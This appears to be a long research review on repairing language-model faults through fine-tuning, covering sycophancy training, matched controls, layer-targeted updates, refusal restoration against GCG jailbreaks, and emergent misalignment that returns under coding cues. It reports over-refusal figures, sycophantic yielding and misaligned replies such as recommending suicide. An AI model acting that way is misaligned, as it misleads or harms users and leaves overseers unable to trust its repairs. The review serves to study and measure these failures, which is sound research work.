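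Training only on unsupported objections can lower *a* to −2. The model then changes its answer 12 per cent of the time, whether or not the user has evidence. Ordinary text contains no objections, so *a* has no effect on it and the KL penalty stays at zero. If the training data also include objections with evidence, where the model should change its answer, lowering *a* alone raises the loss on those examples, so the best solution also raises *b*. With *a* = −2 and *b* = 4, the model changes its answer 12 per cent of the time without evidence and 88 per cent of the time with it.

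In a real model, the weights that handle objections also affect ordinary text, so the penalty would limit some of the change. But it doesn't train the model to distinguish good objections from bad ones. A penalty could protect the right behaviour if its prompts included well-supported objections and the original model handled those well.

No study described here runs a paired test on a repair with a KL penalty on unrelated text. The closest evidence comes from Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which applied the KL penalty to the training prompts instead. With ordinary instructions in the training data, the model refused hardly any more everyday requests, but its refusals on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 16.8 to 98.5 per cent. With matched prompts and the same kind of penalty, refusals on OR-Bench were 57.1 per cent.

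### How far contrasting examples succeed

Research on sycophancy has used contrasting examples long enough to show their value and their limits. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two language models debate trivia questions. They collected cases from the debates where a model should have stood firm and cases where it should have given way. They trained models on either kind alone or on an equal mixture of both, using SFT on the better replies and then DPO.

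With Llama-3.1-70B, training only to resist reduced the rate at which the model adopted misinformation from 61 to 15 per cent, while training on the mixture reduced it to 23 per cent. The mixture did better in another test, in which a user asked the model whether it was sure of its answer. The original model's accuracy fell from 73 to 40 per cent after the question. The model trained only to resist scored just 44 per cent before the question, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs, and its accuracy hardly changed afterwards. The model trained on the mixture scored 73 per cent both before and after.

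Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used a balanced test in which the model should resist in half of the cases and accept in the other half. Average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9 per cent before training to 63.9 per cent after training on the mixture. A model that always resisted or always accepted would score 50 per cent. The mixture therefore taught the models to tell the two kinds of case apart, but they still got more than a third of the cases wrong.

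A developer can sharpen the contrast by changing only whether the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes DPO data in which a user believes a particular answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. Each question appears once with a wrong answer, which the model should correct, and once with the right answer, which it should confirm. The wording is otherwise the same, so a model that always disagrees can fit only half the data.

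With no evidence in the prompt, the model has to decide such cases from what it has already learned. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their models did this after training on the mixture, changing their answer mainly when they assigned the alternative a high probability and their current answer a low one. If a model hasn't learned who composed a piece of music, it can't tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one, however many contrasting examples it has trained on. It can still learn to change its answer when the user provides a reliable source.

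## Controlled comparisons of behaviour that training did not target

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be less rude, and the share of its answers that warn users about risks falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The drop may be due to the polite wording, the length of the new answers, the choice of prompts, or further training of any kind.

A matched control, trained on the same prompts with the same settings but different answers, can separate some of these causes. If the control gives warnings in 32 per cent of its answers, 8 points of the 15-point drop occur without the polite wording. The other 7 come from chance or from some difference between the two sets of training answers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) calls for placebo controls of this kind to distinguish the effect of a particular intervention from general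 drift.

### A change of style in Korean

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) used LoRA on 519 examples to train Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a different style. After training, the share of answers with bullet points fell from 97 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The study also measured two behaviours that the training did not target: admitting that a question can't be answered, and volunteering warnings about investments.

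As a neutral control, Han used the original, long answers to the training prompts, which a copy of the same model had written. For a second control, Han cut these answers off at the end of a sentence to match the length of the style answers. The third used new short answers that kept the original reservations and questions.

The first test used 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The text of each question doesn't contain enough evidence to answer it, so the right response is "unknown". The untrained model gave an answer anyway 18.6 per cent of the time. The table shows how much training changed that figure, in percentage points, for three runs with each set of answers.

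| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Neutral | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Neutral, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, reservations kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

The style training seems to have done little when its runs are compared only with the untrained model, and two of the three runs can't be distinguished from no change. Compared with the neutral runs, it made the model answer 2.34 points more often (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 3.60). The comparison with the untrained model alone would have missed about two thirds of that difference.

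The neutral runs also changed the model's behaviour, even though a copy of the same model had written the training answers. Training on a model's own answers reduced forgetting in several other experiments, but it evidently doesn't keep all behaviour fixed.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of the new style made the model more ready to answer. Shortening the neutral answers also reduced the share containing hedges from 52 to 24 per cent and the share with a clarifying question from 34 to 9 per cent. The models trained on these shortened answers still wrote about 1,300 characters when their length was not restricted. The third control was meant to identify the feature responsible, but its three runs differed by up to 4.2 points, too much to support a conclusion.

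Answering more often also produced more stereotyped answers. Let *A* be the share of questions the model answers and *L* the share of those answers that follow a stereotype. Users then meet a stereotype at the rate S = A × L, and a change from *A₀* and *L₀* to *A₁* and *L₁* splits exactly into

ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL.

In the first style run, *S* rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more often and 0.09 from the second term.

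Reporting *L* alone can be misleading. Han later trained the style model with DPO to reduce social bias, and its stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535. But *L* rose from 86 to 93 per cent, because the other answers fell by a larger proportion, from 223 to 40. Of the 535 stereotyped answers, 517 had also been stereotyped before the DPO training, so the higher share doesn't show that the model had come to prefer stereotypes.

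After that bias repair, the share of answers to ordinary prompts that contained stray non-Korean text rose from 5 to 21 per cent, and simplified Chinese accounted for the increase. This stage had no matched control, so the cause could be the content of the bias examples or something else about the training.

### Losing an ability or using it less

The second behaviour was disclosure of investment risks, such as the warning that investors may lose their principal. Han used 48 prompts and two automatic detectors to count warnings that Korean industry rules recommend. The strict detector found 27.6 per cent of the expected warnings before the style training and 6.1 per cent after it. The looser detector found 36.4 per cent before and 14.0 per cent after. Both rates fell by about 22 percentage points.

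The model might have lost its tendency to give warnings, or it might have left them out because its answers were now so short. To test the second explanation, Han told both models how long their answers should be. At 100 or 200 characters, the difference in their warning rates was indistinguishable from zero. At 400 or 800, the style-trained model's rate was 3 to 5 points lower. Shorter answers are therefore enough to reproduce most of the drop, although this doesn't prove they caused it in the original comparison.

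If a model can still list the risks when asked, it hasn't lost the knowledge, and an instruction in the system prompt may restore the warnings. But a customer who doesn't know to ask is still worse off. Short answers can still include warnings. Han trained the style model on 1,076 answers written under an instruction to disclose risks, but left that instruction out of the training data. The strict detector then found 94.5 per cent of the expected warnings. When asked for 800 characters, this model wrote a median of 620, while the untrained model wrote 1,062.

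The disclosure results are less secure than the KoBBQ results. They have no neutral control, so some of the drop might have occurred with any training on these prompts. The test program also recorded which model it requested but did not check which model replied, and nobody can check this now. Han admits this, but still states in the paper's closing note that the check covered every model in those sections. Median answer length varied about thirteenfold between the models, so it is unlikely that one model produced all the answers.

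The detectors are another source of doubt, because Han did not validate them against human judgement. The strict detector flagged 68 per cent of the cases that the looser one found in the untrained model, 44 per cent after style training and 99 per cent after disclosure training. The measured size of a change can therefore depend on how well a detector fits each model's wording.

### Warm and cold versions of the same conversations

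Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used SFT to make five models warmer. For training data, they took real conversations with language models and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports using 1,617 conversations.

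The warm models had error rates 7.4 points higher on average across four tests of facts, medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods. When users stated a wrong belief, the increase was 11 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four tests was below 10 points.

For the control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold, concise style and trained three of the models on them. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so training on these conversations doesn't cause the errors by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

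They also tested whether the warm models made more errors because their answers were shorter. A statistical adjustment for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. But length is itself a result of the training, so adjusting for it can distort the comparison. Han abandoned a similar adjustment on the disclosure data after it reversed the apparent effect of training. Asking the warm and original models for answers of equal length would be a better test.

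Someone checking only general benchmarks would have had little warning of these side effects. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

### How well a control matches

A control can rule out a feature of the training under study as the cause of a difference only if the control shares that feature. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares harmful and control versions of reward models, which score answers for use in training. In the harmful training sets, the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. In the control set, the preferred answers were 29 per cent longer, and 41 per cent of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers did. A difference between the harmful and control models could therefore come partly from length or punctuation.

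Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used matched controls on a larger scale. They trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, which links the effect to the bad answers.

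The study scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions on the training subject. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The study had only one run for each combination of model and dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Harmless human writing and GPT-4o

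Training a model on harmless answers can still disturb its behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on code, mathematics and general answers written by people. After 5 to 10 training steps, the model began to give some incoherent and misaligned replies. In one version, trained on ordinary Python functions, 8 per cent of replies were incoherent and 2 per cent were misaligned. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested urinating there every morning to assert dominance.

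Misalignment and incoherence rose together. When Wang and colleagues excluded versions of the model above a set level of incoherence, misalignment was below 1 per cent for every dataset. Some replies that seemed malicious may therefore have been merely garbled.

Two comparisons suggest that this is not the usual emergent misalignment. Training on faulty human data, such as insecure code or wrong mathematics, caused only slightly more misalignment than training on good human data, and not consistently. GPT-4o also minimally rewrote four of the datasets, with many changes nearly imperceptible at a glance. Training on the rewrites caused less incoherence and misalignment than training on the originals. The rewrites changed little besides the wording, so unfamiliar wording is a likely cause.

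The starting model also mattered. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned replies 7 per cent of the time, and about half of those replies recommended suicide to users with everyday problems. Training on harmless human data raised the rate to as much as three times that. The replies stayed coherent and mostly of the same kinds, so a developer who checked only for new kinds of misbehaviour would miss the increase.

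### Uneven forgetting across social groups

An average loss can also hide larger losses for some groups. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B to judge whether statements about 13 social groups were toxic, then trained it on general questions. They defined biased forgetting as the fall in accuracy for one group minus the overall fall.

After training on school science questions, overall accuracy on the toxicity task fell by 6.9 points, and accuracy on statements about Muslims fell by 7.4 points more than that. After training on a set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, overall accuracy fell by 38 points to 53 per cent, close to chance, and accuracy on statements about Muslims fell by 10 points more than that.

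Statements about Muslims had the largest loss after all three kinds of later training. The largest of 13 group differences will usually be above zero by chance, but it is harder to explain by chance why the same group had the largest loss each time. The three comparisons used the same first task, though, so they aren't fully independent.

Ung and colleagues also reversed the order of training. Models usually forgot less when the safety task came second, though how much less depended on the pair of tasks. Retraining afterwards on 5 per cent of the safety data restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The toxicity task tests how a model classifies statements, so it doesn't show whether the model's own replies became less fair to those groups.

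### What a developer would have to measure

Reading the training data is not enough to predict such changes. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking data that changes unrelated behaviour. On 64 of the resulting datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly 63 per cent of the time and a frontier model 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The side effects of ordinary repair data may be easier to predict, because this search favoured surprising cases. But Ye and colleagues also cite a real case, in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

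A developer needs to test the original model, the repaired model and a matched control on behaviour outside the repair. The tests should record how often each model answers and how often it declines, how long its replies are and whether they make sense. The developer should keep results for each subject and social group separate. If a useful behaviour becomes rarer, the developer can check whether the model can still produce it by asking for it directly and at a fixed length.

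Detecting a small change requires many test questions. If two models are each tested on 200 independent unanswerable questions, and answer them as often as Qwen3.8-27B did, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 3.9 points. A difference of 2.34 points would equal twice its standard error only with about 2,200 questions per model. Fewer may be enough if both models get the same questions, but more are needed if the questions share wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows the benefit of a larger test. A preliminary run put the effect of harmful training on one behaviour at about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. The later estimate, against a control trained on harmless data, was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

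Testing models on more questions doesn't make up for having too few training runs. With three repaired models and three controls, there are 20 ways to assign the six results to two groups, so even if every repaired model scores higher than every control, the two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the same complete separation gives a p-value of about 0.03.

Any list of tests will miss some changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for them. The method gives the original and changed models the same prompts, compares their free-form replies and proposes descriptions of how they differ. A blinded test on new prompts then checks whether each description distinguishes the two models.

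## Experiments that restrict training to chosen parts of the model

A layer-targeted update trains only selected layers or components of a model and freezes the rest. It is meant to repair a fault without affecting other behaviour, by changing only the part responsible. This assumes that a small part of the model produces the fault and that this part is also the best place to repair it. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. For example, training a later layer to correct the fault may work better than training the layer that produces it.

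### How researchers locate a fault

The simplest methods, such as IRepair, compute the gradient of the loss on examples of the fault and select the parts of the model where it is largest. The size of a gradient measures how strongly a small change in those weights would affect the faulty output, but the effect on other outputs depends on the gradients of other tasks. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) describes MemFlex, a method for removing knowledge. MemFlex computes one gradient for the text to forget and another for the text to keep, then trains only the regions where the first is large and the two point in different directions.

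Activation patching runs a model on two versions of a prompt and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, those activations carried information that mattered. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a form of it called causal tracing, using a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in:

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
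2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Record how far the probability recovers. If it rises to 0.401, the tracing effect is 0.4.

A similar method, path patching, can rank attention heads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used it to study why models back down when challenged. They replaced a head's output on "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" with its output on "I do think that is true, are you sure?" and measured how much less the model favoured an apology over standing firm. In Llama-2 13B, the strongest head had an effect of 5.1 per cent, and only about 4 per cent of heads had a notable effect. Switching off heads in order of importance reduced the share of replies with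 an apology from 100 to 18 per cent.

Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient, as Ma and colleagues did for neurons and attention heads. All forms of patching measure what a component contributes to the current model's answer, but not how well the model would behave after hundreds of steps of training that component.

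### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

Causal tracing often pointed to feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of a model, and ROME, an editing method, rewrites facts in layers chosen on that basis. Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, already produced correctly. If tracing finds the best place for an edit, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

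ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly the failures at the last layer. But the conclusion also held in harder cases. Across four editing methods and several goals, such as erasing a fact, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing also did not show where an edit would spill over least, for example by altering the answer for Marseille when the edited fact was about Paris.

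Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information layer by layer, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer stores. Tracing shows where the information passes on its way to the answer, but researchers can edit the model at many other points.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for truthfulness, which is closer to the kind of behaviour a developer would repair. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

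This is weaker evidence that the method had found the right heads than it appears, because the vectors came from the same activations as the classifiers, so a head with a poor classifier probably also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch then used preference training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to the result of training without any restriction on heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

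### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

Chen, Huang and colleagues used their ranking of heads to develop a repair method called pinpoint tuning, which applies SFT to only the highest-ranked heads. They tuned 32 heads in models with 7 billion weights, 64 in the model with 13 billion and 192 in the model with 70 billion. When a user objects in the training conversations, the assistant keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones.

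Each cell gives the scores before training, after full SFT and after pinpoint tuning, in that order. The first column of scores shows the percentage of right answers that the model kept when challenged.

| Model | Right answers kept | Reasoning (StrategyQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21.2 / 80.0 / 80.3 | 37.0 / 20.1 / 43.8 | 24.7 / 14.6 / 23.5 | 16.5 / 2.4 / 17.7 |
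| Llama-2 13B | 18.9 / 84.1 / 86.7 | 64.2 / 60.9 / 65.3 | 33.9 / 25.3 / 35.5 | 23.2 / 18.3 / 20.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 23.7 / 86.1 / 91.3 | 56.9 / 56.0 / 63.8 | 49.5 / 45.3 / 51.2 | 37.8 / 8.9 / 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 / 78.5 / 84.7 | 65.8 / 8.2 / 66.7 | 42.6 / 32.5 / 43.8 | 29.3 / 20.1 / 36.0 |

Pinpoint tuning repaired every model at least as well as full SFT and did far less damage. Neither method did much to reduce a different form of sycophancy. On questions of opinion, the 13-billion-parameter model agreed with the user 83.5 per cent of the time before training, 80.7 per cent after SFT and 81.3 per cent after pinpoint tuning.

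The paper's further comparisons, all on the 13-billion-weight model, suggest that the choice of heads mattered less than the table implies. After training on 64 random heads, the model kept 74.1 per cent of its right answers, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over five attempts. The selected heads reached 86.7 per cent, but random heads still achieved about four fifths of the improvement. On the only measure of ability reported for both, accuracy before any challenge, the model trained on random heads scored higher, at 49.5 per cent against 47.0 per cent.

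These figures suggest that, when challenged, the model corrected roughly 13 per cent of its wrong answers with the selected heads trained and 18 per cent with random heads trained. The estimates combine averages over several datasets, so the difference may not be real. If it is, the repair may have worked better with the selected heads partly because the model became more reluctant to change its answers in general.

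LoRA applied to the whole network preserved ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning, scoring 66.0 on reasoning and 37.9 on mathematics, so avoiding the damage didn't require identifying which attention heads to train. LoRA repaired the fault slightly less well, and the model kept 79.7 per cent of its right answers.

Changing only a few weights is also not enough to avoid side effects. The DARE method takes the fully trained model, cancels 98.7 per cent of its weight changes at random and multiplies the rest by about 78, which keeps the average effect of the changes on the output the same. The resulting model had as few changed weights as the pinpoint-tuned one, but its mathematics score was 26.9, almost as low as after full SFT.

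The learning rate may also have been too high for full SFT. Both methods started at 0.000005 for this model. Lin and colleagues, working with smaller models on a different task, found that full fine-tuning caused severe forgetting at that rate and much less at 0.000001. Full SFT at a lower rate might have closed much of the gap.

### Separating location from smaller changes

To show that location itself limits side effects, researchers would have to train the chosen part, random parts of the same size and the whole model, each at several learning rates. They could then compare the side effects of runs that repaired the behaviour equally well.

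Suppose full training removes 80 per cent of a fault and lowers general ability by 9 points, while training only the layers where the fault was located removes 80 per cent and lowers ability by 2 points. If full training at a lower learning rate also removes 80 per cent with a 2-point loss, the advantage came from gentler training. If training randomly chosen layers achieves the same result, the advantage came from training fewer weights. The location of the layers explains the advantage only if both alternatives do worse.

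Doing better than a random selection of layers is stronger evidence that a ranking is useful than doing better than deliberately wrong layers, such as those ranked lowest, because a random selection will usually include some suitable layers. IRepair did better than deliberately wrong layers, which shows that some blocks are unsuitable for the repair. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which studies removing facts, compares training the located weights with training an equal number of randomly selected weights and with training the whole model.

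*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for SFT. It looked for the circuit behind each of several tasks, meaning the components and connections that most affect the model's answers. In Mistral-7B, the researchers trained 800 components located this way, 800 random ones or the whole model, while trying to preserve performance on science questions. On arithmetic, training the located components gave better results than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training random ones.

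Their explanation is that circuits move during training, especially in the attention layers. Components that matter little at the start may become important later, so freezing them hinders training. When they located the circuit in an already fine-tuned model and trained only those components in the original model, the results improved substantially. This method requires a full training run first, so it isn't a practical way to avoid one.

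They expected location to be more useful for factual knowledge, which depends more on the feed-forward layers, where circuits move less. To test this, they removed either biological knowledge or the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Each cell gives removal success, then accuracy on science questions, both in per cent.

| Removed | Whole model trained | Random components | Located components |
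|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | 68.5 / 46.7 | 71.6 / 44.1 | 73.6 / 45.7 |
| Pattern continuation | 87.3 / 32.4 | 95.2 / 35.9 | 95.5 / 36.7 |

Locating the components to train gave an advantage over choosing them at random of about two points for knowledge and less than one for pattern continuation. Chen, Chen and colleagues say that results varied little over five seeds, but they report representative figures rather than averages. They also give a single learning rate, 0.00001, rather than one tuned for each strategy, and they did not compare the strategies at equal levels of repair. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the models learned. In the main text, arithmetic accuracy is no higher than before training, but an appendix lists a gain of 33 points from full training on what appears to be the same task. The experiment is good evidence that random components are a hard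 baseline to beat, but weaker evidence about full training.

### When the location is known

When training only chosen weights gives poor results, the reason could be that location doesn't matter or that current methods can't find the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by choosing which weights stored the information. They trained models on personal details of invented people in separate groups, and let each group's details change only a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. The details to remove were stored in different weights from the details to keep.

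They then applied three removal methods and measured whether each had changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a random weight from the true location shows more signs of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the 1-billion-weight model, the best method for removing email addresses scored 0.515. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which both select parts of the model before changing them, did no better.

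When the researchers restricted training to the true location, a simple training rule removed the addresses about as well as the best ordinary method and did less damage to general ability. This shows a precise repair is possible when the fault and the behaviour to preserve use different weights. But the main comparison doesn't include the same rule applied to the whole model or to random weights, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from restricting training to that location.

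Real faults may also be harder to separate from what should be kept. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that differed in how much internal structure the knowledge to remove shared with the knowledge to keep. With the same data and methods, removal did less damage in models with less sharing. Sycophancy may be a difficult case because many of the same heads and neurons are active when a model yields to pressure and when it accepts evidence.

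### Repeated edits and limits on weight changes

A repair that changes few weights can still badly damage a model's other abilities. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four fact-editing methods to three models with up to 7 billion weights and tested eight abilities, including reasoning, summarising and recognising names. Performance fluctuated but tended to fall as they made more edits. In the worst case, a single edit with the KN method changed less than 1 per cent of the weights in LLaMA-1 7B and reduced its scores to nearly zero on every task.

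Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive weight changes that fit the new facts too closely. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. Suppose an edit would change weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 2.0 by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, or 10, 50 and 5 per cent. If RECT keeps one change in three, it keeps the change of 0.05, the smallest in absolute terms. RECT reduces the total change without capping the largest relative changes. It substantially reduced the side effects while keeping over 94 per cent of the editing performance.

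AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts the direction of the changes instead. It allows only changes that preserve the outputs for a set of inputs representing knowledge to keep. For example, suppose a component adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and its output for (1, 1) must stay the same. Raising the first weight by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5 leaves that output unchanged but raises the output for (1, 0) by 0.5. Hsu and colleagues used a similar restriction to repair toxic models.

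AlphaEdit protects only what the preserved inputs represent. In the tests by Boglioni and colleagues, it left the model's general ability almost intact but was the least successful of the methods at removing email addresses. Stronger settings damaged the details it should have kept almost as much as those it should have removed, because the two were so similar in form. A repair of sycophancy would face the same problem, because valid and invalid objections are also similar in form.

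Repeated repair doesn't always cause the collapse seen in the older experiments. In *RESCUE*, five successive repairs hardly changed Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score, although a model in long use might need many more.

### Restoring refusals at one layer

Fine-tuning a model on harmless medical, legal or financial text can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a repair called SPECTRA in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. SPECTRA calculates a change to the weights of one layer without gradient descent.

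It first finds a refusal direction *r* in the original model by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. It then changes the fine-tuned model's weights so that an output *h* of the chosen layer becomes

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r,

where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of *h* that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. If *r* has length 1, the kept part of *h* extends 2 units along *r*, and α is 0.07, the output moves by 0.14 along *r*. Harmless prompts should have a smaller component there and so change less. The restriction is fairly loose, though. In the medical Llama-2 model, Π kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions.

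The comparison of layers covers only this medical model and two adjacent layers, using a version of the method without Π. Fine-tuning had moved the layer that gave the best refusal direction from 14 to 13. Before the repair, 31 per cent of GCG attacks, which add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded. Adding the original model's direction reduced this to 4 per cent at layer 13 and 20 per cent at layer 14. For attacks that manipulate how the software picks tokens, the success rate fell from 18.4 per cent to 10.8 per cent at layer 13 and 11.6 per cent at layer 14, so the layer made little difference. The comparison didn't include random or distant layers, so it can't show that the selection method finds the best layer.

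These experiments show that a model can be repaired in a different place from where the damage occurred. The refusal signal at layer 13 was about a quarter weaker after fine-tuning. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal arriving from earlier layers, rather than from changes to layer 13's weights. The repair strengthened the signal at a later point in the model.

The table gives the percentage of attacks or harmful requests that succeeded before and after the full method.

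| Model | GCG attacks | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medical | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, law | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, finance | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, medical | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, finance | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Most general benchmark scores changed by 2 points or less. The largest loss on these benchmarks was in the financial Gemma model, which fell from 91 to 86 per cent on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On a test of remembering instructions in longer conversations, the same model fell from 29 to 13 per cent, while the medical Gemma model rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Chhabra and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these changes and note that the models were already poor at the test.

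The rate of needless refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. This is a weak test for over-correction because few ordinary instructions resemble harmful requests. Xue and colleagues found that a repaired model can refuse nearly all harmless requests that resemble harmful ones while still answering almost every everyday request.

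## Tests for what training hides instead of removing

A repaired model that passes a test may have lost its fault, or may still show it on other prompts. Likewise, a model that fails a test of ability may have lost the ability or only stopped using it. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change the prompt, the model's activations or its weights and check whether the fault or ability returns.

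### Repairing emergent misalignment with good examples

Penalties and replay can limit emergent misalignment while a model is learning the fault, but a developer who discovers the misalignment afterwards needs a way to repair the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a very simple repair on a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure coding answers. They trained one copy further on secure code and another on correct health advice, in batches of four answers.

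After 35 steps, the misalignment score on 44 test questions was 0.1 per cent for the copy trained on secure code and 0.5 per cent for the copy trained on health advice. (The paper reports 120 examples, although 35 batches of four make 140.) The health advice came from a different field, so the model could stop misbehaving in general without seeing corrected code.

The original fault, writing insecure code, was harder to remove. At the end of the repair, the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the same field reverse the original training more fully, while those from another field mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading. In a broader set of misbehaviours, every kind became rarer, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers also warn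 that light training may not repair other kinds of misalignment.

### The same kind of repair, tested with coding cues

The 44 questions covered subjects such as health, money and power, not programming. Dubiński and colleagues found that cues from the coding data can bring the misbehaviour back after such a repair. They repaired GPT-4o with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, with three runs for each amount. They then asked each model eight general questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt that resembled the coding data.

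After 10,000 examples, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned when the prompt contained the cues. These were concentrated in two of the eight questions, which works out at about 1.6 per cent of the answers to those two. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

The paper gives inconsistent rates for how often the repaired model misbehaved without the cues. The rate is 0.1 per cent in a figure caption and 0 in the discussion, while the results section gives the rate with cues as ten times higher, which implies about 0.04 per cent without them. The counts are also small. If the 0.41 per cent rate with cues covers all three runs, it is about ten answers out of 2,400. A model that gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts could still have a true rate of nearly 0.4 per cent.

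The GPT-4o result would be weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 helpful examples, and with a different set of helpful conversations. Some of the fault therefore probably survives this kind of repair, though it rarely shows. The repair also helped a great deal with prompts that contained cues. In earlier tests of GPT-4o trained on insecure code, coding cues had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent.

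The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful conversations. After training on a mix with 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when tested with the cues. Without the cues, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. Mixing in good data is a form of replay, so tests without cues may make replay look better at preventing emergent misalignment than it is.

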